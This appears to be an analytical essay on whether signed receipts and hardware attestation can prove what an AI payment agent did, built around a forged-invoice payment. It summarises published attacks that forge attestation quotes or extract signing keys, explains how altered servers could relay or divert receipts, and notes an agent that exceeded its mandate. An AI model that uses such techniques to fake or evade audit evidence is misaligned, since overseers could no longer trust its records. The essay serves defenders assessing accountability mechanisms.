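The draft also goes through a payment. A person signs a mandate that lets the software pay one named supplier, up to a fixed amount and before a set date. The record contains hashes of the mandate, the payment order and the service's reply, and a reference to the hardware evidence. Before relying on it, the bank has to check several things that no hardware verdict covers:

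- The mandate is valid and includes this supplier and this amount.
- The hashes match the order and the reply that the bank has seen.
- Nobody has already used the record's action number.
- The attestation result still applies at this moment.

The company in the invoice case would have needed a more specific mandate than this. The forged invoice named a regular supplier and was for a small amount, so it could pass the first check unless the mandate also listed the supplier's bank account.

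### Which attacks a binding stops

Kamimura's list also includes selective omission and changes to the machine after attestation. The table tests all five cases against the two methods.

| Case | Does a quote for each receipt stop it? | Does an attested signing key stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, if the verifier checks the nonce | Yes for a quote that covers a different key; repeated receipts need a unique action number |
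| Relay | Yes, if the approved server submits only its own receipts | Yes, if the approved server signs only its own receipts |
| Diversion | No | Only if the action itself requires the key |
| Selective omission | No | No |
| Change after the check | Partly, since each receipt has a fresh check | No, until the next attestation |

In the relay case, the altered server can still forward the bank's challenge and return a good quote. But with an attested signing key, that quote contains the hash of a key the altered server doesn't have, so it can't sign its own receipt. It could send the receipt to the approved server to be signed. This works if the approved software signs whatever it receives, but not if it signs only tool calls it has forwarded itself. Using the data field requires the same restriction, which a TPM that other programs can use doesn't provide.

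Diversion is harder to stop because the approved server's receipts and quote belong together, so every check on the link between them passes. The vendor wrongly assumes that this server made the payment. The bank can prevent diversion by accepting only payment orders signed by the attested key, so that the altered server can't pay. A vendor without the bank's help can look for the payment in the approved server's receipts. It won't be there, which is a reason to ask about other servers. This check works only because the payment also appears on a bank statement.

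Both methods therefore answer part of Kamimura's objection, but neither meets the demand for an analysis of the whole. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program to check the security of the attestation protocol in *PAL\*M*. Sokolov offers no comparable proof for receipts and quotes, and asks the IETF's attestation working group in the draft whether existing mechanisms already cover the pattern.

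### Where the values in a TRACE record come from

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is the most prominent attempt to put both kinds of evidence in one document. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing products, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). They presented it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation announced in August that it would take over TRACE's governance. Early reports, such as Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026), said that the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine has corrected this because the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE removed all mentions of CoSAI from their statements.

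TRACE had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. This is weak evidence of use, since automated build systems download the same package repeatedly.

AgenTrust's *TRACE* includes a complete example of a version 0.1 record for an agent that processes payments. In the table, "measured code" means software whose hash the hardware evidence covers. The last column assumes that cMCP, the reference implementation, produced the record inside a TEE.

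| Field | Content in the example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile | TRACE version 0.1 | The signing software asserts it |
| iat | Time of issue | The signing software asserts it from its own clock |
| subject | The payment agent's name | The operator's identity system asserts it |
| model: provider, model_id, version | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Someone asserts them |
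| model: weights_digest | A hash of the weights | Measured code can compute it for a local model; for a hosted one, someone asserts it |
| runtime: platform, measurement | AMD SEV-SNP and a launch measurement | The hardware measures the software and signs the report |
| runtime: rim_uri | A link to an AMD server | The signing software asserts it |
| policy: bundle_hash | A hash of the policy files | Measured code computes it |
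| policy: enforcement_mode | Enforce | The operator chooses it, and measured code copies it |
| policy: version | 1.2.0 | The policy's author asserts it |
| data_class | Confidential | Someone asserts it |
| tool_transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | Measured code computes both |
| build_provenance | The build service, a security level and a hash | The build service asserts them |
| appraisal | Affirming, with the verifier's address | A verifier appraises the evidence |
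| transparency | A link to a log entry | The signing software asserts it until someone checks the log |
| cnf | The public key for the signature | Measured code creates it |

Of about two dozen values in the record, the hardware directly attests only two, the platform and the launch measurement. The signature covers the others whether or not they are correct. The example's time of issue is 23 June 2025, but its log entry's name contains a date in June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in the illustration, but a real signature would also cover a wrong time.

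Before it handles any tool calls, AgenTrust's gateway hashes its own code, policy and configuration. On SEV-SNP and TDX, it puts the result in the quote's data field. An altered gateway could submit the original's hash instead, so the bank can rely on this value only if the launch measurement covers the gateway or earlier software that measures it. SEV-SNP's launch measurement covers only the machine's initial memory, so the operator has to include the gateway, or the software that measures it, in that memory. The verifier should also confirm that the hardware evidence covers the key in the cnf field. Otherwise the measurement could come from one machine and the signature from another.

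The scope of this self-measurement has grown. In June 2026, the *cMCP* package page mentioned only the policy files, but the later description adds the gateway's code and configuration. The reference implementation has also moved to version 0.2 of the record, so an auditor reading an old record has to know which version produced it.

**Some valid records provide little assurance.** The gateway can run in an advisory mode, where it logs forbidden calls but lets them proceed. A record from that mode has a valid signature and the correct policy hash, so the bank also has to check the enforcement mode. The gateway also has a software mode for trying it out on any computer, and records from that mode aren't backed by hardware evidence.

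The automatic setting can also pick a TPM on a machine that has stronger hardware. After checking for one of Azure's confidential machines, it looks for a TPM, then SEV-SNP, then TDX, and uses the first it finds. AgenTrust rates the assurance from a TPM as medium and from the other two as high. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the developers had tested their verifier on genuine SEV-SNP and TDX evidence, but had not tested it in the same way on evidence from a TPM. A bank that requires the stronger evidence has to specify the platform.

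The bank must also supply several of the comparison values. The gateway's verification command requires only the record. The approved policy hash, the maximum age and the trusted keys are optional, but without them the bank learns much less from a successful check.

**The record covers calls through the gateway.** Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes that it covers which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy the gateway had loaded. It does not yet cover the tool server, so the bank's side of the payment would need its own receipt. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE's chief executive expects that wide use of TRACE will let people limit what AI models and agents may do and "prove what they actually did," which is broader than what the record now covers.

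By default the gateway issues one record per session, but an operator can configure it to issue one per call. Under the default, forty invoices handled in one session share one signature and one hardware report. The visible entries contain the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. For the payment to the forged account, they would show an allowed call to the payment tool but not the payee or the amount. To find out why the agent paid, an investigator would also need the invoice and the conversation with the model. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), another individual Internet-Draft, defines a signed format for whole conversations, including tool calls and reasoning, and these records can form part of attestation evidence. This draft is also a work in progress without IETF endorsement.

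**The appraisal depends on the verifier.** In the example, the verifier's verdict is the word "affirming" and two web addresses, with no separate signature from the verifier, so a bank that wants independent confirmation has to obtain the signed result or appraise the hardware evidence itself. Siddique expects the software that produces the evidence to remain open, while companies charge for vouching for it, as certificate authorities do for websites. OPAQUE could have a commercial interest in that arrangement. Siddique acknowledges that a commercial authority would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid.

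**The weights of a hosted model.** The example gives a weights_digest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not its source. Anthropic doesn't give customers this model's weights, so a gateway on a customer's server has no file to hash. It can only copy a value supplied by Anthropic, the operator or someone else. AgenTrust bases the model fields on a bill of materials, an inventory of components, which also suggests that the digest is supplied. For a hosted model, the digest is therefore a claim about what the provider runs, even though it appears in a hardware-attested record next to hashes that the gateway did compute. If the provider changed the weights without announcing it, the record would keep the old digest and still verify.

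Turning this claim into a measurement would require evidence from the provider's own machines. Sharif proposes something close to this in another individual Internet-Draft, also a work in progress that the IETF has not endorsed. The provider would attest each deployment of a model, tie a signing key to that deployment and sign every output with the key. The gateway could then store the signed output with the payment receipt. The bank would still have to check how the provider measured the weights and protected the key.

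## How the hardware root of trust can fail

A quote can be trusted only if the key that signs it is secret. Somebody who extracts that key from a server can choose any measurements, firmware version and nonce, and sign the result on an ordinary computer. All the verifier's checks will pass, because the key is genuine and the forger chose the rest of the quote to match. In the invoice case, the company could then show the bank a quote that passes every check for a server that never ran the approved agent.

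### When the suspect owns the machine

Chip makers designed server TEEs mainly to protect a customer from a cloud provider's software, and left physical security to whoever runs the data centre. With action receipts, the party under suspicion may own the server. If the payment agent runs on a server in the company's own building, the company can open the server whenever it likes and decide who is in the room.

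*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in blockchain services. Server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some networks admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

An attacker with physical access to a server can watch the connection between the processor and the memory modules that hold a TEE's data. The processor encrypts this data, but on current servers the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The attacker can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes work out a secret from them. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls this form of encryption a major root cause of the attacks published in 2025.

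Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors.

### Attacks on the memory connection

Since September 2025, researchers have published at least four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the processor and a memory module. The table's equipment costs for WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the university KU Leuven, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

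| Attack | Platforms | Access needed | Equipment | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Researchers recovered an attestation key and forged quotes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access to the motherboard and, on AMD, administrator rights | Under 50 euros | Intel accepts that the method can expose SGX attestation keys |
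| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Researchers recovered an Intel platform key and forged SGX and TDX quotes |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under $200 | Researchers forged TDX quotes; the effect on AMD was more limited |

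According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers needed less than 45 minutes to get a signing key, and Intel's verification library accepted their forged quotes. They used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network, which sent them a secret seed. They advised such networks not to let just anyone join as a trusted machine.

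The platform key in TEE.fail came from a server with Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a bank that insisted on the latest firmware would still have accepted the forgeries. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. This is an obstacle for an intruder, but a company that administers its own server already controls the kernel.

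Chuang and colleagues also ran GPU work with no TEE protection while presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. They extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. If the invoice agent's receipt key leaks this way, the company can sign false receipts without forging a quote.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness. These processors can't tell whether the data they read from memory is current. The researchers built a device that drops selected writes to memory, so the server keeps using old data. On TDX, they switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports. The device runs at full memory speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The researchers have released the design and code, so other attackers will need less skill.

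### What the chip makers promise

The manufacturers do not dispute the results. Intel replied that its memory encryption is not designed to protect against WireTap and Battering RAM, and that it would not register a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. It said that an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the later attack.

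AMD's notices on Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) both state that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations. According to SC Media, Intel and AMD also placed DDRop outside their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to resist.

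These replies are consistent with what the two companies had published before the attacks. A receipt scheme that relies on the chip to restrain the server's owner therefore assumes more protection than the manufacturer promises. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, so the bank has to ask where the server is.

### Vouching for the server's location

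Sakurai proposes a way to answer that question. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the attestation evidence or the manufacturer's certificates. An organisation that runs a guarded data centre issues its own certificate for the identifier of each of its machines. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then checks that the processor's identifier matches the one in the data centre's certificate. If the company extracts the key from a server in its own office, its forged quotes will be tied to that server's identifier, for which the data centre has issued no certificate.

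The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in a prototype for TDX. AMD already offers cloud providers a signing key tied to the provider, and Intel has a similar scheme in which the owner endorses the platform. Sakurai's version works across manufacturers and is open to any organisation.

That openness doesn't help if the company certifies its own server room. The bank needs a certificate from somebody it trusts to keep the company away from the hardware, such as a cloud provider. It would then be relying on the provider's locks and staff as well as on the chip. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines and leaves it to the organisation to prevent tampering before delivery. The prototype's timings are not evidence about either risk.

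### Flaws that need no physical access

Physical security does not protect against flaws that an attacker can exploit through software. The *Fabricked* attack, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the host could also forge attestation reports, and the attack succeeded every time. AMD's threat model covers malicious hosts, and the company issued firmware updates.

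StackWarp, a hardware flaw published in January 2026, lets someone who controls an AMD host run code inside a protected virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), an attacker could recover a private RSA key from a single faulty signature. AMD had released updates for most of the affected server processors in July and October 2025. An operator that had not installed them could have exposed its agent's receipt key even though the launch measurement stayed correct.

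Intel has had such problems too. *SGAxe* describes how researchers recovered an SGX attestation key through a side channel, meaning unintended traces a computation leaves in the processor. They could then pass off fake enclaves as genuine.

### Trust in manufacturers and cloud providers

The bank depends on the chip's manufacturer even if the chip has no flaws. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. The manufacturer could therefore forge a quote in principle, as could a government that compelled it or a thief who broke into its systems. None of the attacks above involved such a forgery, but no check on the quote would reveal one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* names Germany's information security agency, the BSI, among those who question whether confidential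 computing can deliver digital sovereignty.

Outsiders also have few ways to check the design. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, write that AMD publishes no documentation on how its processors protect their root secret. When AMD released part of its security firmware as open source in 2023, an outside researcher found several flaws in it. Publication lets people find and fix such flaws, but it can't show that a particular chip matches the published design.

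With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon is both the manufacturer and the cloud provider. This can work well in a dispute between the company and the vendor, because neither can open Amazon's servers and Amazon has no obvious stake in the result. If the bank suspects Amazon, a Nitro quote is only Amazon's statement about its own machine. With an Intel or AMD server in Amazon's data centre, a separate company at least certifies the chip, but Amazon's staff still have physical access to it.

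### Repairing trust with new versions

After a firmware flaw, the manufacturer has to separate repaired machines from vulnerable ones. AMD does this by giving each firmware version its own signing key. The chip starts from a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. As a simplified example, version 3 might receive the seed after one hash, version 2 after two, and version 1 after three:

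version 3: H(seed)

version 2: H(H(seed))

version 1: H(H(H(seed)))

Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in version 2 to steal that version's value. Hashing it gives the value for version 1, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash and get the value for version 3. Once the bank requires version 3, the attacker can't use the stolen value to forge an acceptable quote.

AMD's signing keys, which change with each firmware version, can be trusted only while the seed used to derive them stays secret. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. An attacker with the seed can calculate the signing key for every version, including future ones, so a higher version number no longer shows that a Milan server is safe. The first step of the attack exploits a flaw in code that AMD built permanently into the chip.

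AMD issued a security notice about that first step but planned no action on the extraction of the seed, reasoning that the attack depends on an earlier flaw it had already disclosed. But Shen and Qin had carried out the whole chain, so the resulting quotes can't be trusted even if the attack depends on that flaw. A cautious bank would refuse quotes from Milan processors whenever it has reason to distrust whoever controls the host.

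### Revoking a leaked key

If one server's key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke that server's certificate. The TEE.fail researchers built an automated service that produced false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers to fetch a version issued after 9 November 2025. The verification tool supplied with the service contained an old copy of the list and would have kept accepting the forgeries. A bank that uses the same stored list for months has the same weakness.

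Revocation also depends on someone reporting the leak. Intel knew about this key because the researchers had published their work, but a company that secretly extracts its own server's key has no reason to tell anyone. Under Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that certified the server can withdraw the server's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

After either repair, the operator needs a new quote, and its software should create a new receipt key in case the old one also leaked. These steps restore trust in future receipts if an update has fixed the vulnerability. They do little against an owner who can reinstall the interposer and extract the next key.

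### A key leaked by June and receipts from January

Suppose the invoice agent began issuing receipts in January, each with its own quote. In June, Intel discovers that somebody has a copy of the server's platform key and revokes its certificate. A verifier with the new revocation list rejects all the server's quotes, including genuine ones from January. An investigator who wants to use the January receipts has to find out when the key leaked and whether there is any evidence from January that doesn't depend on it.

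Anyone with the platform key can forge a quote in June to match a receipt dated January, so a receipt supported only by a quote loses its hardware backing. The receipt's signature may still be valid, but it no longer shows which software controlled the receipt key. The investigator must again rely on the company's log.

As with a stolen receipt key, an independent timestamp from January can keep the receipt credible if the platform key leaked later. The timestamp has to cover both the receipt and the quote, because otherwise a forger could create a matching quote afterwards.

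It is hard to establish that the key was still secret in January. The discovery in June shows only that the key had leaked by then. If the server was in a guarded data centre until the company took it home in April, a physical attack in January is unlikely. If it was in the company's own server room all along, the company might have had the key from the first day. In that case, the timestamp proves only that the record existed in January. Even so, the company would have had to forge the record before it knew which payments people would dispute.

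A second signer also helps. If the bank signed its own receipt for a January payment, the leak does not affect that signature. The investigator can still rely on the receipt as evidence of the amount, account and time, but not of what software the agent was running.

| Evidence from January | If the key demonstrably leaked later | If the key may have leaked before January |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt and quote only | Neither the payment nor the software is certain | Neither the payment nor the software is certain |
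| The same, with a timestamp on both | The quote and receipt are as reliable as before the leak | They existed in January, but may have been false |
| Receipt and quote, with the bank's signed receipt | The payment is reliable; the software is uncertain | The payment is reliable; the software is uncertain |
| All of these | The payment is reliable, and the quote is good evidence about the software | The payment is reliable; the software is uncertain |

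To protect the evidence about the software too, the company could have a second machine measure the agent's code and sign the result. This machine should have a chip from another manufacturer and be kept in another organisation's building, so that a forger would need both machines' signing keys. If both machines were in the company's server room, the same person could attack both.

### Which cheats the hardware still deters

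Defenders of attestation can fairly argue that it is useful even if it can be broken. With an ordinary key file, an administrator can forge a receipt in minutes. Extracting a key from a TEE takes equipment, skill, access and preparation, and somebody may notice. Few companies would do all that to forge a receipt for one payment of 4,200 euros.

The argument is weaker when more money is at stake, because an extracted key can sign any number of quotes. If a company faces claims over 1,000 such payments, worth 4.2 million euros, $1,000 of equipment works out to one dollar per payment. The equipment has also become much cheaper. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $170,000 for a memory interposer setup, compared with under $1,000 for their own and under $200 for DDRop. These figures leave out the expert's time, which probably costs more than the parts.

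| Who might cheat | How well the hardware holds |
|---|---|
| An intruder who attacks over the internet | Well, if the operator installs updates promptly |
| A company that rents a server it can't touch | Well, unless it gets help from the provider or finds an unpatched flaw |
| A technician at the data centre | Poorly, if the technician can also control the server's software |
| A company with the server in its own building | Poorly, if enough money is at stake |
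| The chip's manufacturer, or a government that can compel it | Not at all |

Attestation therefore protects the bank best when the company rents the server from a provider that has no interest in the dispute. The bank could reasonably accept a quote from that server but refuse one from an identical chip in the company's basement.

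## What a valid receipt leaves unproved

Suppose the cryptography is sound. The company kept the signing key in attested hardware, and nobody broke the chip. The quote from 12 March matches the version the vendor approved, and an independent timestamp covers both the quote and the receipt for the 4,200 euros. The company, the vendor, the bank and the insurer accept every check, but they can still disagree about the payment because the same valid record can seem to support very different claims.

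### Eight claims about one payment

The table lists claims that someone might draw from the record, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What supports it | What further evidence it needs | True here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This key signed this record | The signature | The public key from a trusted source | Yes |
| Approved code produced the record | A matching quote that covers the receipt or its key | A review of what the approved code does | Yes |
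| The policy check returned "allow" | The verdict in a receipt from approved code | The policy file and the payment order, to repeat the check | Yes |
| A named person authorised this payment | At most, a name in the receipt | A decision that person signed beforehand for this payee and amount | No |
| The bank executed it | A hash of the bank's reply | The bank's own signed receipt or account statement | Yes |
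| The invoice was genuine | Nothing | The supplier's confirmation, or its digital signature on the invoice | No |
| The agent paid for the right reason | The invoice and the model's recorded reasoning, if somebody kept them | Repeated runs with parts of the invoice changed | Probably not |
| Paying was good | Nothing | The facts about the payment and a standard of conduct | No |

A stronger claim can be true when a weaker one is false. The bank executed this payment although no person had authorised it, so confirming that the money moved doesn't prove that somebody approved it.

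### Authorisation, outcome and effect

The first version of Toraman's draft used a single phrase, "real-world outcome", for much of what a receipt leaves open. Reviewers on an IETF mailing list found in July 2026 that the phrase hid three separate claims. In version 01, still an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, Toraman separates them:

- **Prior authorisation:** a named, accountable party approved this exact action before it ran.
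- **Reported outcome:** an identified system reported how the request ended, by its own definition of success.
- **Physical completion:** an identified witness observed the intended effect, using a criterion fixed before the action.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The finance director could approve an order that the bank rejects for lack of funds. Or the bank could report success, only for the receiving bank to return the money the next day.

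For the forged invoice, the bank accurately reported success, but the payment was unauthorised. The payment succeeded if the criterion was that the account in the order receives 4,200 euros, but failed if the criterion was that the supplier receives the money. Someone has to choose the criterion in advance, because otherwise the company could choose whichever one makes its agent look better.

Toraman forbids signers from presenting a receipt as evidence of any of the three claims. The format has an optional field for an approver's name, but the signer can enter any name. Even if the person named has never held a key, the receipt passes the same checks as if it named the real approver.

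An approver can provide better evidence of approval by signing a decision about the particular action with their own key. The system can then issue a short-lived, single-use permission. Toraman's reference software has such a procedure, although the draft doesn't specify its records. A verifier could confirm from the signature that an approver's key signed the decision, but not that the approver held the device or understood what was on the screen, and a finance director's approvals would be valid even if they approved forty orders in two minutes.

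Evidence of the outcome has a different weakness. The company's own receipt contains the hash of the bank's reply, so the hash is the company's account of what the bank replied. Toraman wants verifiers to compare whoever signed the outcome with the party that requested the action and the party that approved it, and to count the signer as independent only if it belongs to a separate organisation. None of the software the draft reports on can establish that two signers belong to separate organisations.

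Another Internet-Draft, a work in progress that the IETF has not endorsed, lets both the caller and the agent sign the same receipt. It states that even two valid signatures don't show that the action was executed correctly, that each signer observed every field, or that the two didn't collude.

The outcome is easiest to prove when an outside system keeps a public record of it. Kroehl (2026), in *Hugging Face Rebuilt the Timeline. The Agent Could Have Carried It*, describes an agent whose mandate allowed it to buy only one cryptocurrency token, WETH, up to a set amount. It bought USDC instead. The trade passed three checks but failed the check on the token, and anyone can look it up on a public blockchain. Kroehl sells tools of this kind and acknowledges that the registry contains only this one mandate. Bank transfers have no public ledger, so the supplier and the insurer need a statement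 from the bank.

In practice, a "valid" result may prove less than the specification says it does. Toraman built five faulty receipts for a bank transfer rated "critical" for risk and gave them to the project's five verifiers. One receipt marked the transfer as a simulation in one field and as executed in another. A second gave a date in the thirteenth month. All five verifiers accepted all five receipts. Toraman reports that a fix is under way. Until it is in place, a company could cite a receipt like the first as proof that a payment was made or that it was only simulated.

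### When evidence is missing

The insurer asks whether a person approved the payment and receives no signed approval. Toraman requires a verifier to distinguish four results here. The meanings in the table are Toraman's, and the examples apply them to invoices.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not claimed | The signer made no claim on this point | The approval field is empty |
| Not provided | A claim may exist, but the verifier has no acceptable evidence for it | The company mentions an approval by e-mail but doesn't hand over the e-mail |
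| Not applicable | The question doesn't arise | The agent only read an invoice, which needs no approval |
| Indeterminate | The evidence doesn't settle the question | A signed approval gives the amount but not the account |

The verifier checks only the files it receives, so none of these results proves that nobody approved the action. A signed approval could be in a folder that nobody sent.

A missing approval record can sometimes indicate whether a payment was approved, if the verifier knows how often staff approve such payments and how reliably the company records approvals. Suppose staff personally approve 900 of every 1,000 payments of this size, and 99% of those approvals leave a signed record. Then 9 approved payments have no record, and neither do the 100 unapproved ones, so the chance that a payment without a record was approved is 9 in 109, or about 8%. If only half of the approvals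 leave a record, the chance is 450 in 550, or about 82%. The verifier usually doesn't know how reliably the company keeps records, and so can't tell which conclusion to draw.

Toraman also requires that when one file fails a check, the verifier must not attribute the failure to another file, so it must ignore forged checkpoints. The project's own software breaks this rule. When Toraman gave the five verifiers a complete, untampered chain and a checkpoint signed by an attacker, all five reported tampering.

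A record can also omit how a fact was learned. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, an essay by the developer of a recording tool for coding agents, proposes labelling each important fact as, for example, observed, inferred, missing, redacted or unknown. In the essay's example, the line "Test suite passed" could come from the test program's exit code or from the agent's own summary. Similarly, the software may record that the bank executed the payment because it received the bank's confirmation, or because it received no error and assumed success.

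### How a manipulated agent earns a flawless receipt

The document the system processed was false, so the criminal didn't need to defeat any of the security measures. The policy check correctly found that 4,200 is less than 5,000, and the approved software signed an accurate record of that result.

A receipt for a genuine invoice from the same supplier on the same day would contain the same agent, tool, policy hash and verdict as this one, and its quote would have the same measurements. The times and the hashes of the orders and replies would differ, but they differ between any two payments, and the hashes don't indicate which order resulted from fraud.

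The checks compare the record with a key, earlier records and approved software, but none compares the invoice with anything the supplier knows. A guardrail with reliable information about suppliers could make that comparison, although guardrails that rely on a model's judgement miss many cases. Without the comparison, a reliable agent is more likely than a faulty one to pay the criminal.

A valid receipt could even delay discovery of the fraud. If the accounts staff review only payments with failed checks, they will never look at this one.

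### Permitted actions that do harm together

A policy that checks each action separately can allow every step of a harmful plan. If the criminal sends twenty forged invoices for 4,200 euros each, the company loses 84,000 euros, but each payment is under the limit and gets an "allow" receipt.

The company could add a rule that no account may receive more than 10,000 euros a month. The policy check would then need a record of earlier payments. It would allow two payments to the same account, for a total of 8,400 euros, and refuse a third. But if the criminal spreads the twenty invoices over ten accounts, each account receives only 8,400 euros and the company again loses 84,000 euros.

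Different kinds of permitted action can also cause harm when combined. Suppose an agent is allowed to open one supplier's contract to check a price and to e-mail a second supplier to ask for an offer. If it includes the first supplier's confidential price in the e-mail, the receipts show that it opened a file and then sent a message. Because they contain hashes, they don't show that the price went from one to the other. If a second agent sent the e-mail, the evidence may also be split between two chains that nobody compares.

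*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes checking actions beforehand instead of recording them afterwards. For selected actions, the agent would have to attach a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies stated constraints, and the receiving service would reject the action if the proof were missing. The bank could require proof that a payment stays within the monthly limit, without seeing the company's other payments.

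This is stronger than a receipt because it can prevent a violation, but someone still has to write the right constraint. The payment for the forged invoice would have met a limit of 5,000 euros. Requiring the supplier's signature on the invoice would have stopped it, provided that the supplier signs its invoices and keeps its key safe.

Receipts are still useful after harm that no rule anticipated. An investigator with the whole chain can see, for example, that twenty payments to new accounts followed twenty similar e-mails. A person has to recognise the pattern, because the verifier will report every receipt as valid.

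### Recorded reasoning and motive

The company may have kept the text the model produced before it requested the payment. The conversation format by Birkholz and colleagues, another individual draft without IETF endorsement, has a place for such reasoning traces. Suppose the trace reads, "Regular supplier, amount within limit, new account confirmed by staff." A signature can show that this text was in the record by a certain time. If the software is attested, the signature can also show that the model wrote the text, rather than someone at the company.

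But the model also generates the reasoning, which can be incomplete or wrong about what led to the payment. The model might have paid because the logo was familiar and then produced a plausible explanation. Otsuka and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was built, can't prove why the agent acts as it does or whether its actions match what the person it acts for intended.

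Experiments are better evidence of the cause. The investigator could run the same agent on the forged invoice 100 times with the memory it had that day, and 100 times with a copy of that memory that omits the line about the confirmed account. Suppose the agent pays 90 times with the line and 5 times without it. The line clearly affects whether the agent pays, whatever the reasoning traces contain. If the line never stops a payment that the agent would otherwise have made, it caused 85 of the 90 payments, and the chance that it caused the one on 12 March is about 94%.

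Measurements and receipts make this experiment possible because they let the investigator confirm that the weights, prompt and invoice are the originals. If a provider has since changed the agent's model, nobody can repeat the experiment properly.

Even a convincing result of this kind identifies only which part of the input mattered. The word "motive" suggests the agent wanted something, but an agent can believe a false line in an invoice without wanting to harm anyone.

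### What "proof of behaviour" means

Suppliers sometimes describe these systems in much stronger terms. In its announcement of TRACE, OPAQUE (2026) quotes its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying of models and agents that people can "prove what they actually did". In the same announcement, Mahesh Wagh of AMD promises independent evidence of where an organisation's AI ran and "how it behaved once in production".

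Fulkerson's next sentence is narrower and easier to defend. It describes a record of what ran, which policies the system enforced, what data was involved and which tools the agent invoked. *TRACE v0.1*, the package's own description, claims much the same. On this reading, "what they did" means tool calls under a known policy, and TRACE can provide good evidence of the calls that pass through its gateway. Wagh's phrase is also reasonable if "behaved" refers to those calls and the policy decisions about them, which a measurement made at launch doesn't cover.

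Most readers will take it to mean more than that. If someone asks what the agent did on 12 March, the natural answer is that it paid a criminal, but a TRACE record contains no evidence of this. The press can stretch the claim further, as when Infosecurity Magazine calls TRACE a "tamper-proof" receipt. OPAQUE calls the record "tamper-evident", which means that someone can still change it, but a check will reveal the change.

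*Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) makes the strong claim, proof of behaviour, in its title. It is another individual Internet-Draft, still in progress and without IETF endorsement. A policy gate checks each action before it runs. If the gate refuses, the software must sign and store a "denied" receipt before it reports the refusal. If the gate allows the action, the software carries it out, adds a hash of the result to the receipt, then signs and stores it.

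The record of refusals is the most useful part, and ordinary logs of completed actions may lack it. If the key is safe and the gate runs outside the agent, as Dembowski recommends, a "denied" receipt is good evidence that the gate refused the action. The best reading of "proof of behaviour" here is proof of how a stated policy treated the actions that reached the gate.

But Dembowski also claims that the absence of a "denied" receipt "proves the policy was not consulted". Taken literally, this contradicts the protocol, since consulting the policy produces no such receipt when the policy allows the action. Perhaps Dembowski means the absence of any receipt, but that isn't proof either. The software signs and stores the receipt for an allowed payment only after the bank has replied, so if it crashes after the policy check but before storing the receipt, there will be no receipt even though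 the policy was consulted. Dembowski also warns, in the section on security, that whoever holds the signing key can rewrite the chain, and that an agent can bypass the gate by starting a chain without a policy.

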